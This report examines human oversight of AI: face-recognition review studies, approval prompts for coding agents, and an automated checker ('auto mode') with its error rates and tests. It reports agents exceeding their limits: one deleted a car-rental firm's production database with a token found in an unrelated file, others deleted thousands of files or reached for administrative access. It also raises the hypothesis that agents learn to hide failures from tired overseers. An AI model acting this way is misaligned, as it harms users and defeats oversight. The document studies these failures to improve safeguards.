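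Before the assisted round, only 12 of the 160 participants predicted that they would beat the system's 95% accuracy. People who said they trusted the system improved more than those who did not, but they still fell short of its accuracy.

A reviewer who accepts every verdict never overrules a correct decision, but also catches no errors. People shown a verdict tend both to miss errors and to overrule correct decisions. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, participants often failed to correct the system even when its only errors were on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly. They also overruled many of its correct decisions.

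In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether pairs of photos showed the same person, before and after seeing the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the verdict improved their accuracy overall, most of all when the photos had been on screen for only two seconds. On pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell, so some of them had abandoned a correct answer.

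Telling people how accurate the system is does not solve the problem. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 94 people verdicts from a system that was right about 93% of the time. They described the same system as 95% accurate in one round and 70% accurate in another. When told 70%, participants overruled more of its correct decisions, and its errors misled them somewhat less. Their overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two descriptions.

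Another approach is to collect the person's judgement without showing them the algorithm's verdict, then average it with the algorithm's score. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with existing test results from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners. They measured accuracy as the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. The algorithm scored 0.947 alone, and the averaged judgements scored 0.962. But about a quarter of the person-algorithm pairings did worse than the algorithm alone.

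Averaging helped when the person's own score was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's. When the researchers averaged only in those cases and used the algorithm alone in the rest, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947. They chose the cut-off using the same data, so some of the extra gain may be luck. The algorithm also dates from 2015, and fewer people would probably score close enough to a better one to help. Averaging also gives the person no power to veto a match.

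### Evidence from other tasks

The same pattern appears beyond face recognition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

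The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. On bird photos, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers become less able to correct an AI as it overtakes them at the task.

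These experiments used many different tasks, and their results varied widely. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments provide little evidence about other arrangements. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the most harmful errors.

Later work on generative AI has found much the same. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this analysis was exploratory and cannot show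 that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### A wrongful arrest

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In his lawsuit, he accuses the detective of relying solely on the match and failing to verify his identity properly, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also alleges that department policy treats a match only as a lead.

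In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, the detective did not carry out the human review that the department's rules required. Evidence of Osorio's whereabouts cleared him, and no comparison of photos could have revealed where he was.

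*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, from the civil liberties group ACLU of Georgia, describes several other US arrests in which an officer checked the match only by comparing the two faces. In others, police put the matched person's photo in a line-up with people who looked less like the suspect, and witnesses picked the matched person. The group attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. EU law requires a second reviewer for some biometric identifications, but the same resemblance could mislead that reviewer unless they also look at other evidence.

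## Coding agents supervised by approval prompts

Coding agents write, change and run software, and many of them began with the strictest oversight structure, approval before each action. A developer who supervises a coding agent has to judge dozens or hundreds of commands a day while trying to get other work done, whereas people in the face recognition experiments only had to judge pairs of photos.

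### A session with approval prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, changes files on a developer's computer and runs commands in its shell, the text interface for controlling the computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, proposes an edit and waits until the developer approves it. The agent then asks to run the tests, edit a second file, install a missing package, run a short Python script that clears temporary files, and run the tests again. Every request is reasonable, and the developer approves them all.

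The developer can also reduce the number of prompts by clicking "don't ask again", by writing a rule that always allows a certain kind of command, or by starting the session in a mode that skips all prompts. A rule may allow more than it seems to. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

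Other safeguards have gaps that are just as easy to overlook. In *Critical incident*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that an agent had deleted a Documents folder outside the project. According to the reply, Cursor's protection for outside files covered only its editing tools, not shell commands that delete files.

Reading prompts carefully doesn't fully solve this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell how a command will affect files. In the session above, the prompt might show the name of the Python script but not which files the script treats as temporary.

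### Approving, bypassing and interrupting

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were as broad as the Python rule.

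A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell them apart, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the planted commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and concerns something the developer has a view on. But the rejection rates for plans and commands measure different things. Developers often reject a plan only because they want a different design, and someone who is very good at judging designs can still miss a dangerous command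 an hour later.

Reading every prompt properly would also take over an hour a day, assuming 200 prompts at 20 seconds each. The programmer Simon Willison agrees with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, and found that experienced users of Claude Code gave it full automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

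Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves each step can redirect the agent at the next prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also gives other possible reasons: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings start everyone off with approvals. The difference may also arise partly because the new and experienced groups contain different people. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, which few casual users would do.

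Why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it.

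Experienced users seem to be steering the agent, and the move from approving to watching looks sensible for ordinary work, because software is easy to test and most mistakes in it are easy to undo. The figures are much weaker evidence that these users would stop a rare, destructive command. They would have to notice it and react before it finished, whereas they usually interrupt because of problems that develop over minutes.

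Oversight also gets harder as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's public interface, through which other companies run their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These are Claude's estimates and are probably too high, because it sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day, one or two of them would be irreversible, few enough for a person to read each request carefully.

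The agent can also stop and ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This form of escalation works only when the agent treats the situation as uncertain.

### How developers check an agent's work

Usage records don't show what people were looking at when they clicked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead draws on interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily for professional work, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who are at Microsoft. The interviewer let participants explain what oversight meant to them, then asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

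Developers did much of their oversight before the run. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They did very little during the run. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. After the run, they reviewed the code.

This is in tension with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents. Both can be true if people interrupt in response to crude signals. Some of the developers noticed trouble because a run was taking unusually long or the conversation had taken too many turns, which is consistent with the 17% of interruptions that were for slow or stuck agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues think their participants skipped live monitoring because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly.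 That reason is weaker now that people leave agents running for hours, although people probably don't want to watch for that long either.

To get through the review afterwards, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
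- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

Tests are the best of these, because they check what the code does rather than how the agent describes it. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. But tests only cover what someone thought to test, and a test of a booking form will pass even if the agent has deleted something elsewhere. Using the plan as a stand-in is riskier, because it was written before the agent ran into any difficulty. Another participant gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but different models often make the same mistake.

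While others took shortcuts, two developers matched their effort to how serious a mistake would be. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. The other let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Developers mainly lacked information and familiarity with the code. Several felt they had little control over how the agent operated, and some did not know which model they were using or what happened to the data they gave it. Code they had not written took longer to understand. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how to change a font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Correcting the agent mid-run often failed, so they stopped it and started over.

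Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could review in full. Their sample is small and mostly from one company, and their findings are based on what people said they did. The participants were experienced developers with generous resources, so the researchers expect other users to find oversight harder.

Reading an agent's log might be more useful than these developers assumed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, annotated by Claude. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, long before it became apparent. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who checks only the plan and the final result would miss most of this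 evidence.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that the company's customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date.

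The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also gave permission to delete data. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, apparently along with its backups.

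The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the data and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Its explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. But Crane says the rules it listed did match the instructions Cursor publishes and those in his own project, and he concludes that written instructions to a model cannot be the only layer of safety.

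Requiring approval before each command could have stopped the deletion, because the request contained the word "volumeDelete" and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production, so a developer might have made the same guess as the agent. Someone approving their two-hundredth command of the day might not have read the request at all. It is unclear from Crane's account whether Cursor was asking for approval at the time.

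Approving a plan would probably not have helped, because the agent turned to deletion only after hitting an unexpected problem. Watching the agent would probably not have helped either, because a person would have had only nine seconds to react. Speed is a general problem in supervising coding agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

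The more dependable remedies lay outside the agent. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The type of action would trigger this escalation, so it would have worked even though the agent went ahead without asking. Because deletions of whole volumes are rare, the person receiving the message would have had a reason to read it.

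A delay before deletions became final would also have worked. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that deletions made through the company's website already took 48 hours to become final, while those made through its programming interface, which the agent used, were immediate. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with a 48-hour window he could have cancelled the deletion, and checking the agent's action afterwards would have been enough. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface and to the deletion of backups.

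Limiting the agent's access beforehand, a form of human command, is harder than it sounds. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all carry full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens restricted to a single project or environment existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing production web addresses might not have unless it also barred deleting production data. Cursor's settings now offer further limits. Cursor's *Run modes* describes instructions that send chosen kinds of command to a person for approval, and a sandbox that lets commands run without full access to the machine.

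This incident shows how a capable agent on a routine task can reach something far more valuable than the task itself, through access its supervisor doesn't know it has. A single incident isn't enough to tell how often agents do this.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Even with better tokens and delays, people still have to judge an agent's work, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that doing so makes them worse at judging it.

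In their account, someone who uses a coding agent wants the task finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. Judging each step properly means tracking the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions, at a speed the agent sets. People cope by making quick, routine judgements, which usually turn out fine. Meanwhile, their skills fade from lack of use, as Bainbridge warned would happen to industrial operators. Each successful task therefore leaves them slightly less alert and less practised for the next, and a more reliable agent gives them fewer chances to notice the decline.

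The newer part of the argument concerns training. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent, confident and easy to skim. If a company counts those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce more work of this kind, and these will be even harder to oversee. This happens whenever approvals don't reflect careful scrutiny, even if nobody intends it. An agent could also learn to leave its failures where it predicts its overseer won't look.

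There is strong evidence that attention declines, from laboratory monitoring as well as from coding tools. The evidence for declining skill is weaker, since Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' own accounts and on broader research into AI use, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Most of this concerns people who hand work over to an AI, which is not quite the same as overseeing one. A developer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon might lose little skill. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential". The usage figures make it more credible, because approvals that people grant 97% of the time, often without reading, would be a poor measure of good work.

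Passi, who worked on both this paper and the interviews with developers, also wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) with Ranjit Singh. Its thesis, stated in the subtitle, is that AI agents require more than humans in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite it among the few works that address whether effective oversight is even possible in a given system.

### Remedies and how well they are supported

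Mitchell and colleagues propose that agent developers and the organisations using the agents share the job of keeping overseers capable. Support for their main remedies varies considerably.

| Remedy | What people would do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions, though not on long streams of commands |
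| Breaks and shifts | Stop before attention fades, and divide long tasks among several people | Good for breaks, from vigilance research and airport screening |
| Rotation | Move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it | Research on simulated monitoring and on supervising several unmanned vehicles |
| Preserved skill | Regularly do the underlying work without AI | Indirect: unused skills fade, so practice should help |
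| Planted errors | Review work containing known mistakes, and rest or retrain after missing them | Airport use and experiments, with benefits mainly for the kinds of error planted |
| Separate roles | Have someone approve the work who does not benefit from its approval | Mostly an argument about incentives |

Friction needs the most care, because an approval prompt is already a form of friction and people learned to click through it. Friction can work only if demanding questions are rare, so the paper recommends letting an agent act alone within set limits and finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. This approach fits the finding that users push back on plans far more than on single commands, but it suits only changes that someone can still undo. Friction is also a commercial problem, because early evidence suggests that users like systems less when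 those systems reduce overreliance.

Although practice that preserves developers' skills is easy to justify, it is hard to schedule, because an organisation that adopts an agent to save time has to spend some of that time on practice, and the benefit appears only when something goes wrong. The skills that the pilots in the flight simulator had lost were mostly mental, so a developer might gain more from diagnosing a fault unaided than from typing out routine code.

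The paper also suggests measuring the overseers, for example by checking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer judged on reading time can leave the prompt open without reading it. Two further measures, both new proposals, are whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

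Unlike the other measures, breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on a tired person recognising that they are tired.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they unfold, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic's figures show that people do change how they supervise as they gain experience, but it is not known whether their new habits catch serious errors.

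Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but notes that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface fixes an exhausting workload. The interviews support this, since developers could see the agent's reasoning but mostly didn't read it. Better tools could still help people who do read the prompts. A prompt that said "this will delete the production database" would have given a reader at PocketOS something to act on.

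The third objection is that agents will become so well aligned with human wishes that vigilant oversight will be unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that existing rules already require oversight, and that agents trained on human preferences inherit the weaknesses of the people who supplied those preferences. The last point is the strongest, because it applies even if the training method works perfectly.

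None of these replies rules out letting another machine handle routine approvals, and the paper lists automated checks as a supplement to human review. Anthropic went further in August 2026, when it began making an automated check the default reviewer of Claude Code's actions, while still advising developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

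## Coding agents supervised by automated checks

Anthropic calls its automated check auto mode. While the coding agent works, a second AI model reviews its riskier actions before they take effect, and a person steps in only in certain cases. Auto mode was optional when Anthropic introduced it in March 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Auto mode is a form of escalation, so its safety depends on which actions the second model reviews and how many harmful ones it lets through.

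### How auto mode decides

Most actions are not sent to the second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can always read files, search text and write plans, because these steps change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where version control (a record of earlier versions) lets the developer inspect and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project folder and tasks the agent hands to other agents go to the second model.

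Developers' own permission rules still apply in auto mode, except for very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command. Auto mode suspends these because they would exempt the most damaging commands from the check.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't influence the model's decision to approve an action. It removes the results because a web page or file may contain text that an attacker wrote to manipulate AI systems (prompt injection). As a result, the model sometimes lacks the context to evaluate an action. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

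Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the check worse at spotting real cases of overreach. Showing the model only the actions, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the model also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The model decides in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. It applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs or searching for usable credentials. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action, and it is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked for read-only access to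 billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, or stops if the agent is running unattended. If the second model fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Developers can write rules that always require a person's approval for particular actions.

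A person therefore hears about actions the check has blocked repeatedly, but not about a harmful action it wrongly allows. The agent is also less likely to raise doubts itself, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

### Error rates in March 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates for the quick one-word answer alone and for both stages together.

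| Test set | Size | Error | One-word answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false blocks from about 850 in 10,000 actions to about 40. A single false block does little harm, since the agent usually finds another route, but false blocks count towards the limit of twenty. A long session of harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average with the one-word answer alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. However, the reasoning stage also makes the check miss about nine of the 52 overreaching actions instead of three or four.

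Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). The sample is large enough to show that the check misses a meaningful share of real overreach, but too small to detect a modest improvement. If a revised check caught four of the nine missed cases and still caught all the others, the improvement would still not be statistically significant by a standard test.

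Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set omits overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to choose between designs, which tends to make the chosen design look better than it is. The set doesn't show how often agents overreach, so nobody can use it to estimate how many harmful actions get through in a month. The false-block rate, between 0.3% and 0.5%, is much more reliable, but it covers only the work of Anthropic's own staff.

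In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

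Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but arguably worse for people who carefully reviewed every action. Whether it was an improvement overall therefore depended largely on how many people reviewed carefully.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers from a research company did coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

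The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 of the commands and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
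| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone and 143 for the tester alone.

Those six extra catches would take a lot of human time. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each action. Reviewing a million actions would take about 5,600 hours and, at the testers' rates, would stop about six dangerous actions that the check would have allowed, or one for every 900 or so hours of review.

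The testers also caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They refused only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few unusually deceptive ones could account for much of this difference.

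Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Approval fatigue is still the most likely explanation for the difference, given the laboratory evidence on monitoring. But it can't be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands, because those who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six.

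### How far the result extends

Anthropic designed and paid for this experiment, and it benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer. But the gap is large enough that it is hard to attribute to small design choices. Willison also reports that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone there uses auto mode, so the company takes the same risk itself. An independent repetition would still be valuable, especially if it also measured how often people and auto mode blocked harmless commands.

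A bigger difficulty is that the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose customers depend on a database has more reason to read a command that might delete it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The testers also lacked the knowledge that makes a real user's review useful. Auto mode's typical mistake in March was to misjudge what the user had consented to, which only the user knows. A tester in an artificial project has no old branches to keep and no colleague whose files might be deleted. The experiment may therefore understate how often a real user who reads the prompt would catch what auto mode misses.

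It is good evidence that people who answer a stream of prompts provide little protection, and that an automated check can do far better on obvious dangers. It doesn't test a person who receives one request a day about an irreversible change to a system they know well. Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes changes is consistent with this. *Permission modes* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

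In May and June 2026, Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

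This evidence is weaker than the experiment because flagged sessions are a selected group. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, including 63 seriously harmful ones that the safety systems all flag. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though neither mode is safer. Users could also choose their mode at the time. If cautious developers kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual approval would look worse for that reason alone.

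Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

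Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the recent Claude models when they ran with no check, so the first result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

### When the user's request is vague

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute this result to a different workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%.

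*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 128 tasks to investigate why such misses happen. It tests Claude Code and two other coding agents with similar checks, OpenAI's Codex and the Chinese agent Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved.

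During the original runs, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Neither the agent nor the checker could have known these rules, so it is debatable whether the checker made a mistake or the user gave poor instructions. Replacing the checkers' models with stronger ones didn't solve the problem. When the researchers resubmitted 84 out-of-scope actions, Codex's usual model approved 77 and a stronger model approved 82.

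Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, for instance that it may delete only files that belong to the user and to a named part of the system. They had each checker judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions | Approved without stated limits | Approved with stated limits | Permitted actions blocked, without and with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
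| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The figures for Claude Code are the least certain, because it missed 10, 13 or 16 of the same 24 actions in different runs under identical conditions. The improvement in all three is still too large to dismiss. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action, so a clear limit may help more by guiding the agent than by informing the check.

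The limits in this experiment came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users would forget some. Some of the remaining misses occurred because Anthropic deliberately withholds context from the checker. For example, a checker given the rule that the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs can't apply it without information about who owns job abc123. In a separate test with several models as the checker, stating the limits reduced misses to 9%, and adding the tools' results reduced them to 2%. Anthropic would have to weigh this gain against the greater exposure to prompt injection.

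### Whether automated checkers fail independently

A second check helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, both will miss only 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they fail on the same actions. The vague requests described earlier suggest that checks can fail together when they lack the same information, as three companies' checkers did. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness shared by checkers that read only a command's text. These checkers can't tell when a command that is harmless in one project would be destructive in another.

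Auto mode also uses one Claude model to check another. The checker doesn't see the agent's explanations, so it can't adopt the agent's reasoning, but the two models could still misinterpret a request in the same way.

Models from different companies share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, he would have expected fewer than one.

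A standard formula converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The models were fairly old by late 2026. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli found a similar result when models chose the better of two answers.

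*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) makes combining models look more promising. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

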